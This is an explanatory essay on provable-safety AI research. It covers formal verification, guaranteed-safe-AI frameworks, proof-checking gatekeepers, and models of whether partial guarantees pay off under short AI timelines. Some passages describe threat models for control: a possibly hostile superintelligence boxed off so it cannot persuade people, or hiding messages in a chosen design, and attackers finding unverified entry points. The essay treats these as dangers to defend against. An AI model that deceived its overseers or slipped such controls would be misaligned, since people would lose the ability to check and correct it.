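# Does provable-safety research pay off before it is finished? Partial guarantees and short development windows

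## What does provable-safety research try to build, and how long was it expected to take?

Provable-safety research is a branch of AI safety that seeks mathematical proof that an advanced AI system will stay within stated limits. It grew out of formal verification, which engineers have used for decades to check chip designs and critical software. AI developers today mostly establish safety by testing a system for bad behavior and fixing what they find before release. Provable-safety researchers object that testers can try only some of the inputs, and that a very capable system, or a person misusing one, may find an input that nobody tried. Few of these researchers hope to prove that a large neural network is itself trustworthy. They usually plan to keep the network behind a barrier and let out only results that come with a proof of safety.

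### A proof and what it rests on

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a system meets a specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise written statement of what the system must do. For example, a function might compute the absolute value of a whole number x by returning −x if x is below zero and x otherwise. Its specification could be that, for every whole number x, the result is at least zero and equals either x or −x.

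A tester could run the function on a million numbers and still know nothing for certain about the rest. The proof needs two steps. If x is below zero, the function returns −x, which is above zero and is one of the two permitted values. If x is zero or more, the function returns x, which is at least zero and is the other permitted value. There is no third case, so the function meets its specification for every whole number. (Drop the second half of the specification, and a function that always returns 0 would pass too, with a flawless proof.)

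For real programs, people check such proofs with a proof checker, a small program that mechanically tests whether a proof is valid, whoever or whatever wrote it. *Provably safe systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) gives the example of MetaMath, a proof system whose checker takes 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the length of the proof. Finding a proof is much harder, because the number of candidate proofs grows exponentially with their length. Splitting the problem helps. Finding two separate proofs of length n means searching 2ⁿ + 2ⁿ candidates, while finding one proof of length 2n means searching 2²ⁿ. At n = 20, that is about two million candidates against about a trillion. Verification languages such as Dafny automate part of this search, and the programmer supplies hints, for instance a statement that stays true on every pass through a loop.

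Provable safety is attractive for AI because proofs can be easier to check than to find. People can let a system they do not trust at all search for a proof, and trust only the 300 lines of code that check it.

They also have to trust a few other things. Many computers store whole numbers in 32 bits, which leaves room for −2,147,483,648 at one end but only for 2,147,483,647 at the other. The absolute value of the lowest number does not fit, so such a machine will typically return the same negative number. The proof above is still valid, but it is about mathematical whole numbers, which have no such limits. Everything a proof assumes makes up its trusted base: the hardware, the proof checker, the specification and any unverified code around the verified part. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) points out that attackers have broken some formally verified systems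 through the physical properties of the underlying hardware.

### From programs to AI systems

To prove that an AI system that designs medicines or runs a power grid is safe, researchers first need to describe how its outputs affect the world. Without that description, nobody can write "this output harms no one" as a mathematical statement. Ordinary software verification can often do without it; an absolute-value function, for example, changes nothing outside the computer. Dalrymple and colleagues use the name guaranteed safe AI for the family of approaches that combine a mathematical description of these effects, called a world model, with a safety specification and a verifier to bound the risk from an AI system. The verifier must produce a quantitative guarantee, such as a proof or an upper limit on the probability of failure, that the system meets the specification relative to the world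 model.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to err on the side of including too much. Suppose the AI system drives a car. Nobody can predict exactly what a pedestrian will do, but a modeller can write down a broad set of things a pedestrian might do and require the proof to hold for each of them. The guarantee is then sound without any theory of pedestrian behaviour. But if the set is too broad, the proof will succeed only for a car that stays parked.

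Dalrymple and colleagues rank the possible versions of each part by how much safety each version would bring if someone built it successfully.

| Part | Bottom of the ladder | Middle | Top |
|---|---|---|---|
| World model (levels 0–5) | None; assumptions stay implicit in the training data | Level 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have audited in full | Level 4: models with a proof that they are sound simplifications of physical law. Level 5: no model, because the specification must hold in every possible world |
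| Safety specification (levels 0–7) | None | Level 3: hand-written rules for a few properties that are easy to formalize | Level 7: everything humans might want, in every context |
| Verifier (levels 0–10) | No quantitative guarantee | Level 4: an automated tool that hunts for inputs that cause failure | Level 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure. Level 10: the same, with a proof short enough for a person to read |

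Strong guarantees, in their view, need a verifier at level 8 or above. Formal proofs don't need level 10, because a person who understands the checker does not have to understand the proof. The three scales are separate, and a high level on one does not make up for a low level on another. For example, a level 9 verifier used with a level 1 world model, which is a black-box simulator trained on data, gives a rigorous bound only on what happens inside the simulator. Engineers can also mix levels within a single system. They might describe their own sensors very rigorously and the parts that involve people much less so.

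### One proposal at the gate

A gatekeeper is a checking layer that lets an AI system's output take effect only if a proof of safety comes with it. David Dalrymple, who directed the British government's program in this field until 2026, described one possible case that year in *Alignment with Awakening*, an interview on the Cognitive Revolution podcast. In his example, a superintelligent system that may be hostile has the task of designing a protective mask.

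1. People state the problem in the language of the world model: a mask of a certain cost, weight and filtering efficiency. They then add a ranked list of tiebreakers, perhaps fifty of them, such as the smoothest surface or the most uniform curvature, until only one design can come out on top.
2. The AI system works inside a sealed computing environment. It looks for the design and writes a proof, starting from the scientific statements in the world model, that the design meets the specification and that no other design beats it.
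3. The proof checker goes through the proof line by line.
4. If every line holds, the design leaves the box and people can manufacture the mask. If one line fails, nothing leaves. No human has talked to the system at any stage, so it has had no chance to persuade anyone.

The tiebreakers ensure that there is exactly one right answer, so a hostile system can only give it or withhold it. Without them, several designs could be equally good, and the system could choose among them for its own purposes, for example to engrave a hidden message.

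Unlike a mask, a controller for a power grid keeps acting after delivery, and the world may change until it no longer matches the model. For such cases Dalrymple and colleagues want a monitor that compares incoming observations with the world model, and a trustworthy backup that takes over when the two disagree. Switching off is not always an option, as with a car in motion. They also suggest that permission to operate could expire, so that the system has to pass verification again before it continues.

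### Plans for the whole world

Each gatekeeper protects against one use of AI. The complete program, as its designers first imagined it, would equip every developer able to build advanced AI with gatekeepers covering all of its dangerous uses.

Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, and Omohundro, of the organization Beneficial AI Research, extended this to the hardware in their 2023 proposal. Their basic unit is proof-carrying code, software that comes with a formal proof that running it will satisfy certain specifications. The computer scientist George Necula introduced the idea in the 1990s for much more modest purposes. Tegmark and Omohundro want chips that run only this kind of code. They would add "provable contracts", which are secure devices attached to drones, laboratory machines and factories that check compliance with a rule before any physical action takes place. AI may write the code and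 the proof but not the checker, and humans keep control of the specification, with help from AI.

They work through a scenario in which terrorists try to use AI to design and release a virus. The design program will not produce a design without a proof that the design is safe for humans. The data center will not run an uncertified program, the chip factory will not sell chips that lack the safety checks, and neither the DNA synthesis machine nor the drones meant to spread the virus will start without their own proofs. They acknowledge that these safeguards depend on global industry standards, which suppliers of powerful hardware everywhere would have to follow.

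Tegmark and Omohundro base their claim that provable safety is the only guaranteed route to controllable AI on Kurt Gödel's theorem that any statement that holds in all models of a theory has a proof. Computers have finitely many states, so if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there must be some way to violate it, and a sufficiently powerful adversary may find it. This argument is about a formal description of the machine, so its force depends on how well the description fits. The paper also lists much more modest targets, such as a computer that provably no one can enter without valid credentials, and Tegmark and Omohundro promise "immediate improvements in AI safety" from these. Unlike the larger plan, which needs worldwide cooperation, these projects need almost nobody's permission.

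Dalrymple had proposed a larger-scale plan in 2022, under his online name, davidad. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI* proposed separating three jobs that a single neural network might otherwise do together: learning how the world works and what people want, planning, and acting in real time. The aim was to end what he called the acute risk period without creating worse dangers. AI systems would help scientists write an enormous world model that people could still understand. Representatives of different groups would state what they wanted, a formal procedure would work out a bargain between them, and a verifier would check the resulting strategy against the model before anyone deployed it.

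Dalrymple's plan depended on several assumptions, which he stated openly. The world model had to be feasible. There had to be some set of understandable limits that would keep humanity safe if the AI system respected them. *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, a 2023 explanation by Kolly and Segerie that Dalrymple proofread, illustrates this with his comparison: a person who knows nothing about music can still protect their hearing by keeping the sound below 80 decibels. Time limits had to keep the system from locking in its own decisions. AI had to be able to speed up the checking without affecting its correctness, and the method had to work "soon enough" that a sufficiently large coalition would gain by switching to it. If any assumption failed, Dalrymple expected to notice before deployment, so that the attempt would be "a flop rather than a catastrophe". However, a failed attempt would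 not protect anyone from the AI that other people were building in the meantime.

Kolly and Segerie write that major laboratories would have to agree to stop building larger models for at least a year, and that AI would already have to be close to human level to write the world model. Dalrymple thought the project would cost less than the Large Hadron Collider. His draft later grew into Safeguarded AI, a £59 million program at ARIA, Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis*, the program changed course when AI advanced faster than expected and international agreement on gatekeepers became less likely.

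### Four ways to prove less

Dalrymple and colleagues recommend an "anytime" portfolio, with some safety method ready whenever a given level of AI capability arrives. They write that "quick partial successes" with their framework are plausible and useful. A partial guarantee is a proof limited to one component, one domain, a short period or a stated probability.

The component can be an operating-system kernel, the innermost program of a computer. People have built one, seL4, and proved properties of it, with an amount of labor that Tegmark and Omohundro call gargantuan. Programs that run on top of the kernel may still be full of errors. For a single domain, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest a DNA synthesizer that provably cannot make certain pathogens. That guarantee would not cover the safety of AI in banking or war, and does not need to for this purpose.

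The same world model can support a much stronger safety claim over a short period than over a long one. Suppose someone has proven that a system meets its specification for n steps relative to a world model, and the model may be wrong at each step with probability at most ε. Then the system should meet the specification in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is one in a thousand, this lower bound is 99 percent over ten steps, 90 percent over a hundred and 37 percent over a thousand. The proof is also usually easier to find for a short period. Renewing the system's permission to run every hundred steps does not remove the accumulated risk by itself, because someone also has to use the pause to compare the model with what happened and correct it.

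A probability bound does not offer certainty. In the interview, Dalrymple gave the example of a proof that the chance of three hurricanes at once is below 1 percent. A model that supports such a proof only has to rule out some possibilities, without predicting the weather years ahead, which nobody can do.

Most real guarantees will be partial in several of these ways. For example, a guarantee might only bound the failure rate of one machine for one day.

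### The window, the arrival date and the takeoff

Whether provable-safety methods can be ready in time depends on three quantities that people often confuse. The arrival date is when someone first builds AI able to cause a catastrophe. Takeoff speed is how fast AI moves from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. The development window is the time between now and when a safety method must be working.

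We can compare two hypothetical futures as seen from 2026, assuming for simplicity that AI becomes dangerous at about human level. In the first, human-level AI arrives in 2040 and goes far beyond human ability within a month. In the second, it arrives in 2029 and takes eight years, until 2037, to get equally far. The later arrival date favors slow research by giving it fourteen years, but researchers spend those years with tools weaker than themselves and no dangerous AI to show them where their methods fall short. Everything then has to work immediately, because a month leaves no time for repairs.

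In the 2029 scenario, researchers have only three years before the first dangerous systems appear, far too few to complete the whole program. They then have eight more years before the hardest adversary appears, with human-level AI available to help write proofs. The systems of 2030 or 2032 might be weak enough for a verified component or a well-guarded laboratory to stop them. The research therefore has between three and eleven years, depending on which systems it is supposed to stop.

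Governments could change these quantities too. Rodriguez and Cox describe a 2026 scenario by the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo and his colleagues, *AI 2040: Plan A*, in which the United States and China make a verified deal to ban runaway intelligence explosions, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of within a few years. Such a deal would mainly slow takeoff, giving the most ambitious methods more time even if human-level AI came on schedule.

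The window for developing a method can also close well before advanced AI arrives if many people need to adopt the method. Kolly and Segerie's 2023 roadmap schedules formal commitments from the laboratories by 2028 and an international consortium by 2029. A proof of concept after that would have been too late for the plan, whatever AI could do by then.

### How long for the complete program?

The forecasts are few and rough. In the 2026 interview, Dalrymple recalled that when he wrote down his plan in 2022, he expected it to take 5 to 10 years, which means completion between 2027 and 2032. Many people found this crazily short. He said Connor Leahy, co-founder of the AI safety company Conjecture, had estimated 30 to 60 years, which means completion between 2052 and 2082. Both forecasts rely on Dalrymple's memory, and they may not describe the same finished product. Dalrymple expects the first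 useful tools for world modelling at the end of 2027 and counts that as on schedule, but having those tools is a long way from having every powerful developer use them.

Even on its proponents' optimistic figures, the program would be finished only at about the time the danger arrived. In September 2023, Tegmark and Omohundro cited median estimates from the forecasting platform Metaculus for when artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, would arrive. The estimates were 2027 or 2032, depending on the definition, which are also the first and last years of Dalrymple's range. On Leahy's estimate, the program would finish decades too late. By 2026, Dalrymple had decided that 2027 to 2032 was itself "kind of too late", and that the method would have needed to be ready already to prevent the deployment of extremely dangerous AI.

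So the people who fund and do this work have to consider that it may stop partway. Some of what they have built by then, perhaps a verified kernel or a locked-down laboratory, may protect something as soon as it is finished. Other parts may be useless until every piece is in place and every developer has signed up. Which parts are useful early, and are they enough to justify the research when nobody knows how long the development window will be?

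## How does the shape of the payoff decide what a short window costs?

Suppose a research program needs eight years and the development window closes after six. The unfinished work might be worth three quarters as much as the finished program, or nothing, depending on how value grows as the work goes on. A small model shows how much that growth pattern matters.

Let D be the number of years that the complete program takes and W the length of the window in years. When the window closes, researchers have done a share s = min(1, W/D) of the work. With D = 8 and W = 6, s is 0.75. Any window of eight years or more gives s = 1. The value of the work at that point is v(s), on a scale where 0 means no program at all and 1 means the complete program. Most of the disagreement about provable safety comes down to a choice between three shapes for v:

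- Threshold payoff: v = 1 if s = 1, and v = 0 otherwise. Nothing counts until everything is in place.
- Proportional payoff: v = s. Half the work brings half the value.
- Back-loaded payoff: v = s³. Half the work brings an eighth of the value.

A program that stops after six of its eight years is then worth 0, 0.75 or 0.42.

The model assumes that researchers complete the same share of the work every year, but real research rarely progresses that evenly. In a 2014 essay on problems of unknown difficulty, Owen Cotton-Barratt of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute warned that nearly all of a problem's difficulty may lie in a single sub-question. A team that has finished seven of its eight tasks may therefore have done only a tenth of the work.

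### Where the shapes come from

Economists have studied these shapes in work on how separate efforts combine. Hirshleifer's *From weakest-link to best-shot* (1983) examines public goods, which benefit everyone no matter who pays for them. The usual theory adds up all the contributions, so each one counts, as in the proportional payoff. Under Hirshleifer's weakest-link rule, the community gets only as much as its smallest contributor provides. His example was an island where each resident maintains one stretch of the dike. Adoption of gatekeepers could work this way too. If nine developers use them and a tenth, equally powerful developer does not, the tenth can still cause the catastrophe, so adoption has a threshold payoff even when every gatekeeper works perfectly.

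Hirshleifer also described a best-shot rule, under which only the largest contribution matters. A proof checker fits this rule because once someone has written a good one, everybody can copy it.

Hirshleifer showed that people underprovide public goods less under the weakest-link rule than under the usual adding-up rule, and more under the best-shot rule. Under the weakest-link rule, islanders who neglect their own stretch of dike flood themselves, whereas under the best-shot rule someone can wait for another person's proof checker and get it for free. Harrison and Hirshleifer (1989), in *An Experimental Evaluation of Weakest Link/Best Shot Models of Public Goods*, had people play such games in turn and found strong support for the theory. The result is less encouraging for gatekeepers, because the islanders all want to stay dry, while a developer may doubt the danger or hope to win a race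 by leaving the gatekeeper out.

The back-loaded payoff resembles the production process modelled in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (Kremer, 1993). A mistake in any one of several tasks can spoil the result, so output depends on the product of the tasks' qualities. The name comes from the space shuttle Challenger, which exploded because one minor seal failed in the cold while the rest of the machine was in order (Collins, 2013, *Kremer's O-ring theory of economic development*).

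Suppose the complete program consists of three parts that all have to work. If researchers advance all three together, each part reaches quality s, and the whole is worth s × s × s, which is the back-loaded payoff. With twenty parts it would be s²⁰. Such a program has only 0.12 of its full value when it is 90 percent done, so its payoff is close to a threshold. The order of the work can also change the shape of the payoff. If researchers finish the parts one after another, the product stays at zero until they start on the last part, so with three equal parts all the value comes in the final third of the work.

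When the parts do not need each other, their values add up. If researchers choose the most valuable parts first, early work may yield more than its proportional share of the total. Cotton-Barratt's essays suggest that returns diminish in roughly this way in a field made of many separate problems, with each doubling of resources producing about the same benefit.

### A worked example

The following numbers are only illustrative. The complete program takes eight years. The window is 2, 5 or 10 years, with probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3.

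| Window | Probability | Share done | Threshold | Back-loaded | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 0.4 | 0.25 | 0 | 0.016 | 0.25 |
| 5 years | 0.3 | 0.625 | 0 | 0.244 | 0.625 |
| 10 years | 0.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected value | | | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 |

The expected value is the average over the three windows, weighted by their probabilities. The two-year window is the most likely, but it adds nothing to the threshold value and only 0.006 to the back-loaded value, less than 2 percent of the total. It adds 0.10 to the proportional value, about 17 percent of the total.

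The same figures also follow from the chance that the window is still open in each year, which is 1 for the first two years, 0.6 for the next three, and 0.3 for the last three. The threshold payoff depends only on the chance that the window is still open at the end of year eight, which is 0.3. The proportional payoff is the average chance over all eight years, which is 0.59. The back-loaded payoff is a weighted average, in which the last year has a third of the weight and the first year has 1/512. Someone who believes in a back-loaded payoff should therefore care almost as much about the late years as someone who believes in a threshold.

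Forecasts of when AI will transform the world allow a rough check on the 0.3. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), the philosopher Toby Ord set out Daniel Kokotajlo's forecast for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. It gives a 28 percent chance that such AI arrives during the current American presidential term, 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after that and 24 percent for later. An eight-year program that started when Ord wrote would finish in 2034, so on this forecast it would have a 24 to 37 percent chance of being in time. Ord's own median is 2038 for AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned, with an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away. On his forecast, the same program would have a 50 to 80 percent chance of being in time. The two-year window is also plausible, since Rodriguez and Cox give the end of 2028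 as Kokotajlo's median for the full automation of AI research.

These are dates for AI capabilities, and the development window may close earlier if developers first have to agree to adopt the method.

### What faster work is worth

If researchers found a way to finish in four years, with the same uncertainty about the window, the expected values would rise to 0.60 for the threshold payoff, 0.65 for the back-loaded payoff and 0.80 for the proportional payoff. The threshold payoff would gain the most, 0.30, compared with 0.27 for the back-loaded payoff and 0.21 for the proportional payoff.

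The reason is the five-year window. At the old speed, researchers don't finish the program in five years. At the new speed, they finish with a year to spare, so its value under a threshold payoff rises from 0 to 1. Under a proportional payoff, the work done in five years at the old speed was already worth 0.625, so the extra speed adds only 0.375. The proportional payoff also gains in the two-year window, where the share done rises from a quarter to a half, but not enough to make up the difference.

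This advantage comes in jumps. If researchers cut the program only from eight years to six, the threshold value does not change, because no window in the example closes between six and eight years. The proportional value would rise by 0.10 and the back-loaded value by 0.11. Shortening a threshold program raises its value by exactly the probability that the window closes between the new finishing date and the old one. The program gains nothing from the two-year window until it takes two years or less.

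Money alone may not shorten the work. Ord's 2014 essay *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* uses the term serial depth for work whose stages have to follow one another, like the floors of a skyscraper. Extra workers help less with such work, which is a reason to start it early. Ord was less sure of this point than of any other in the essay, and noted that the examples in business research seemed to involve a couple of years at most. Whether AI can shorten the stages themselves by writing proofs is a separate question.

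### When nobody knows how long the program takes

The example assumes that the complete program takes eight years, but estimates range from 5 to 60. In a 2014 essay, Cotton-Barratt considers this kind of uncertainty for a threshold payoff, where a problem is completely solved once people have spent a certain amount of resources on it and not solved at all before then. If nobody knows even roughly where the threshold is, he suggests treating each doubling of resources as equally likely to reach it. If the threshold lies between a and b, the chance of success with resources z in that range is then log(z/a)/log(b/a).

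Suppose the complete program takes between 2 and 32 years. Under this rule it is equally likely to take 2 to 4, 4 to 8, 8 to 16 or 16 to 32 years, so the median is still eight years. The chance of finishing is 0 in a two-year window, 33 percent in a five-year window and 58 percent in a ten-year window. The expected value of the threshold program is 0.27, close to the earlier 0.30, but more than a third of it now comes from the five-year window. If the range is instead 5 to 60 years, from the bottom of Dalrymple's forecast to the top of Leahy's, the chance of finishing is 28 percent in a ten-year window and zero in the shorter ones, and the expected value is only 0.08.

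A threshold program is worth nothing if the window closes before it is finished. Uncertainty turns the sharp step in its payoff into a smooth curve of expected value, so each year of work seems to add value of its own. But the curve only describes what forecasters know before the work starts.

### Three corrections

So far the model credits the program with all the value that exists when the window closes, but some of that value would have existed anyway. Cotton-Barratt therefore recommends comparing outcomes with and without the extra investment. Suppose chipmakers and cloud companies would do the first quarter of the work for their own commercial reasons. With a two-year window, the program then adds nothing under a proportional payoff, and its overall expected value falls from 0.59 to 0.34. Under a threshold payoff, the expected value stays at 0.30, because a quarter of the work was worth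 nothing on its own. The pieces that are useful early are often the ones somebody else would pay for. Researchers can avoid some of this loss by leaving that quarter to the companies and starting on a part that nobody else would do.

Other people's work can also hurt the threshold program more than the proportional one. A ten-year window gives governments and competitors more time to get involved. If they would finish the entire program on their own in half of the cases with a ten-year window, the threshold value halves to 0.15, while the proportional value drops only to 0.44.

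An unfinished program can also do harm through false assurance, when people rely on a guarantee for more than it covers. A laboratory might cut its security staff because the operating-system kernel comes with a proof. Suppose this harm subtracts 0.1 from the payoff whenever the program is incomplete. Each of the three expected values then falls by 0.07. In the two-year case, the program's work is still worth 0.15 under the proportional payoff, but it is worth −0.08 under the back-loaded payoff, so the world would have been better off without the work.

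Early results may lose value as AI grows stronger. A barrier that stops the systems of 2029 may not stop those of 2032, so partial results last longer if takeoff is slow. If partial results keep only half their value on average, the proportional payoff falls to 0.44 and the back-loaded payoff to 0.34. The threshold payoff does not change, because the model assumes, generously, that the complete program works against AI of any strength.

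| Expected value, with each correction on its own | Threshold | Back-loaded | Proportional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Companies would do the first quarter anyway | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.34 |
| Others would finish everything in half of the ten-year cases | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.44 |
| False assurance costs 0.1 while the program is unfinished | 0.23 | 0.31 | 0.52 |
| Partial results keep half their value | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.44 |

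The sizes of these corrections are invented, and different sizes would change the table. But partial guarantees lose a lot of their lead if they mostly duplicate commercial work, and people can investigate whether that is true of each component.

### Is it better to work early?

Ord argued in a 2014 essay that specific research done long before a danger arrives could quite plausibly have less than a tenth of the value of the same research done later. Researchers are nearsighted, he wrote, and may choose the wrong risk or the wrong approach, do what others would have done anyway, or struggle with a task that later tools would make easy. He preferred to spend the early years setting the direction of the field and helping it grow. At the time, the median date for roughly human-level AI in a survey of experts was 2040, or 2050 among the most prominent researchers, and Ord expected most of the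 risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away.

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, gave a reason for working on early dangers first. Many people will be able to prepare for AI that arrives late, but only those working today can prepare for AI that arrives soon. If returns diminish, the less total work a scenario will ever receive, the more an extra hour on it is worth. He compared AI arriving within 20 years with AI arriving 20 to 70 years later, and multiplied three ratios:

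- how likely the soon scenario is relative to the later one (a median estimate of 0.22 among his colleagues);
- how well-aimed present work on the soon scenario is relative to present work on the later one (1.5);
- how much total work the later scenario will receive relative to the soon one (10).

The product of the ratios is about 3.3, so extra work on the soon scenario has roughly three times the direct value of extra work on the later one. Cotton-Barratt then built a second model, in which work done now attracts more work later, and in that model the later scenario came out ahead by about half. He doubted both models and thought the truth was somewhere in between. The estimates behind them also vary widely. With the lowest estimate for the third ratio, 1.4, work on the later scenario would be worth about twice as much in the first model. On the other hand, forecasters like Kokotajlo now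 think AI will more likely than not arrive before 2035, Cotton-Barratt's cutoff for "soon", and their probabilities would raise the first ratio from 0.22 to above 1.

Diminishing returns make extra work more valuable in a short window only if the work has some chance of succeeding in that time. If an all-or-nothing program certainly needs eight years, an extra researcher contributes nothing in a two-year window, however neglected the problem is. Cotton-Barratt's argument therefore favors projects that can finish in time.

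More recent writers disagree about how much extra weight short windows deserve. An essay in the newsletter Multiplier replaces the single deadline with important decisions about AI spread over time, some of them made after AI has become very powerful. It uses a rough estimate from the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that 15 percent of the importance falls before 2029, 25 percent in 2029–2032, 20 percent in 2033–2036 and 40 percent later. On that estimate, a program that finishes in late 2034 would be ready for between 40 and 60 percent of what matters, which is much better than the 0.30 in the worked example.

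But the essay then triples the importance of the years before 2029, because fewer people are working on the problem then and it is easier to aim at, and divides the importance of the years after 2036 by three. This puts 44 percent of the total weight before 2029 and 13 percent after 2036. The program that finishes in late 2034 is now in time for only 13 to 32 percent of the weight. The author admits that these multipliers may be totally wrong, and they affect the result more than the forecast does.

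By contrast, Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) estimates that a future without an AI takeover is worth 30 to 50 percent more if AI research becomes fully automated by 2035 rather than by 2027, mainly because a very fast transition makes extreme concentration of power more likely. Someone would therefore have to reduce takeover risk by 30 to 50 percent more in the 2027 world to do as much good there. The note tentatively concludes that experienced researchers can do this and that funders usually cannot, because it is hard to spend large sums well in a hurry. If that is right, a long threshold program suits a government agency with money to spend better than it suits an experienced researcher who could switch to other work right away.

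### What "robust to a short window" means

In the model, work is robust to a short window if it keeps a substantial part of its full value, after the corrections, in the shortest window that people take seriously. If the eight-year program gets only two years, the proportional payoff keeps a quarter of its full value before any corrections, the back-loaded payoff keeps less than a fiftieth, and the threshold payoff keeps nothing. "Substantial" has no natural cutoff, but the back-loaded and threshold payoffs fall below any reasonable one.

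A more robust program is not necessarily more valuable on average. The four-year threshold program has an expected value of 0.60, and the eight-year proportional program has 0.59. But the threshold program has a 40 percent chance of producing nothing, while the proportional program always produces at least a quarter of its value.

A funder who only wants to avoid disappointment would choose the proportional program. *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, a 2026 interview with Rob Wiblin, calls this reasoning a mistake because the aim should be to maximize impact, not minimize regret. In *Broad Timelines*, Ord applies the point to writing a book, which takes about five years to have an effect. He sees a one-in-five chance that transformative AI comes first, so the book keeps 80 percent of its expected value. A book is close to a threshold project, and he still thinks such projects are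 often worth starting. With Kokotajlo's median of 2030, the same book would lose more than half its expected value.

How much robustness a project needs also depends on what else people are funding. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn considers what an AI company should do if it has two or three years and will accept a delay of at most three months. His plan assumes no major scientific breakthroughs and relies on better versions of existing tools, such as monitoring a model's reasoning, restricting what it can do and keeping its weights secure. A funder who already supports enough of this short-window work can take on a threshold project that pays off only in the longer windows.

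## Why might provable safety be worth little until it is complete?

Many people who doubt that provable safety can pay off early accept that the proofs are sound, but doubt that a proof about one part of the world protects much while the rest has none. There are three arguments for this view: a system can fail through any part that nobody has verified, a capable attacker will find that part, and a developer without a gatekeeper can cause a catastrophe however careful the other developers are. Someone can accept one of these arguments and reject the other two, because each counts against different goals.

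### From parts to a whole

Computer scientists use assume-guarantee reasoning to combine proofs about separate components. Each component has a contract that specifies what it may assume about its surroundings and what it guarantees as long as those assumptions hold. To prove something about the whole system, they have to show that every assumption follows from the guarantees of neighboring components or from known facts about the outside world.

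Suppose a program has two parts, a reader and a storer. The reader passes messages from the network to the storer, and is proved never to pass on a message longer than 1,000 bytes. The storer is proved never to write outside its own area of memory, provided that messages have at most 1,000 bytes. Writing outside that area is a classic way for attackers to take over a program, and together the two proofs show that no message from the network can cause it. A year later, a colleague adds an unverified backup tool that hands messages directly to the storer, including one that is 5,000 bytes long. Both proofs are still valid, but the storer's proof doesn't cover messages that long, so the program is now open to attack.

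Two contracts can even rely on each other. For example, two pumps on one pipe might each have a controller that keeps the pressure within limits as long as the other controller does the same. This is sound, though it looks circular, if each controller's behavior in one second depends only on what the other did in earlier seconds. The pressure starts within limits, so both controllers keep it there for the first second, and therefore for the next, and so on. But if either controller fails to do this even once, the argument no longer holds for either of them.

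A program that has been proved correct can still have bugs in the parts the proof doesn't cover. *Infosec Decoded Season 6 #27* (sambowne and Spindler, 2026) discusses lean-zip, a data-compression program that AI agents proved correct in the proof assistant Lean. Someone then used Claude to fuzz it, which means running a program on enormous numbers of odd inputs to find ones that break it. The 105 million runs turned up two bugs, both outside the code that the proof covered.

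Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026) reports five vulnerabilities in three of CE Labs' cryptographic libraries. CE Labs replied that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code itself. Both sides have a stake in the dispute, so CE Labs' account of where the bugs were is not independent. If CE Labs is right, the proofs held for the code they covered, but people who used the libraries were still exposed to bugs in the unverified code.

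### Ten ways in

The last few proofs can provide most of the safety benefit. Suppose a system has ten entry points, each open to attack with probability 0.5, independently of the others, and a proof closes an entry point for certain. If engineers have verified k of the ten, the chance that at least one is open is 1 − 0.5¹⁰⁻ᵏ. This chance is 0.999 with no proofs, 0.969 with five, 0.5 with nine, and 0 with ten. The first proof lowers the risk by about 0.001, the first five together provide about 3 percent of the total reduction, and the last proof lowers the risk by 0.5.

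Most of the payoff comes near the end of the work here, but that depends on three assumptions that won't hold everywhere: the attacker tries every entry point, one open entry point is enough to break in, and unverified entry points are insecure. The table shows how the chance of a break-in differs when two of these assumptions change.

| Entry points verified | Attacker tries all, each open with probability 0.5 | Attacker tries only one, at random | Attacker tries all, each open with probability 0.05 |
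|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.999 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| 5 | 0.969 | 0.25 | 0.23 |
| 9 | 0.50 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If the attacker has time for only one attempt, the benefit of partial proofs is exactly proportional to the share of entry points proved safe. It is nearly proportional if the entry points were already fairly secure. Proofs that arrive one at a time therefore help a carefully built system more than a sloppy one, though the sloppy one needs them more.

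Partial verification can be worth little even if the entry points are not independent. Suppose all ten have the same flaw, so that either all are open or none is. The risk then stays at 0.5 until engineers have verified the tenth, when it falls to zero. The exception is a flaw in code that all ten share, where one proof about that code is enough. The zero at the bottom of the table is optimistic. If each verified entry point still has a 1 percent chance of being open, because the specification is wrong or the hardware misbehaves, ten proofs leave a risk of almost 10 percent.

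The best reply to the composition argument is to change the design so that one verified barrier stands between all ten entry points and the thing engineers most want to protect, such as an encryption key. An attacker will still get into the system with probability 0.999 but will not reach the key. Protecting the key therefore takes one proof instead of the ten needed to protect the whole system. Operating-system kernels like seL4 can serve as such barriers, and some have worked in practice.

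The barrier's guarantee also depends on assumptions, typically that the hardware works as described and that nobody has copied the key to the wrong side. But these assumptions are few and in one place, so people can check them. As long as one entry point has no proof, the composition argument therefore defeats the claim that nobody can break into the computer, but not the claim that someone who breaks in cannot read the key.

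### An attacker that finds the gap

A more capable attacker is more likely to find a way through an unverified entry point, and Tegmark and Omohundro's argument from Gödel's theorem concerns a very powerful attacker. In the discussion under the post *Provably Safe AI Worldview and Projects* (Goldhaber and Omohundro, 2024), Omohundro wrote that powerful AI systems can use formal models to search for weaknesses, so in a hostile world someone will probably exploit any software, hardware or social system built without proofs.

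In the entry-point example, a stronger attacker is more likely to get through each unverified entry point. When that probability was 0.05, partial work reduced the risk almost in proportion to the number of entry points verified. At 0.99, a system with nine of its ten entry points verified can still be broken into with probability 0.99, so almost all the benefit comes from verifying the last one. The same half-finished work therefore loses most of its value as AI improves, even if the code doesn't change.

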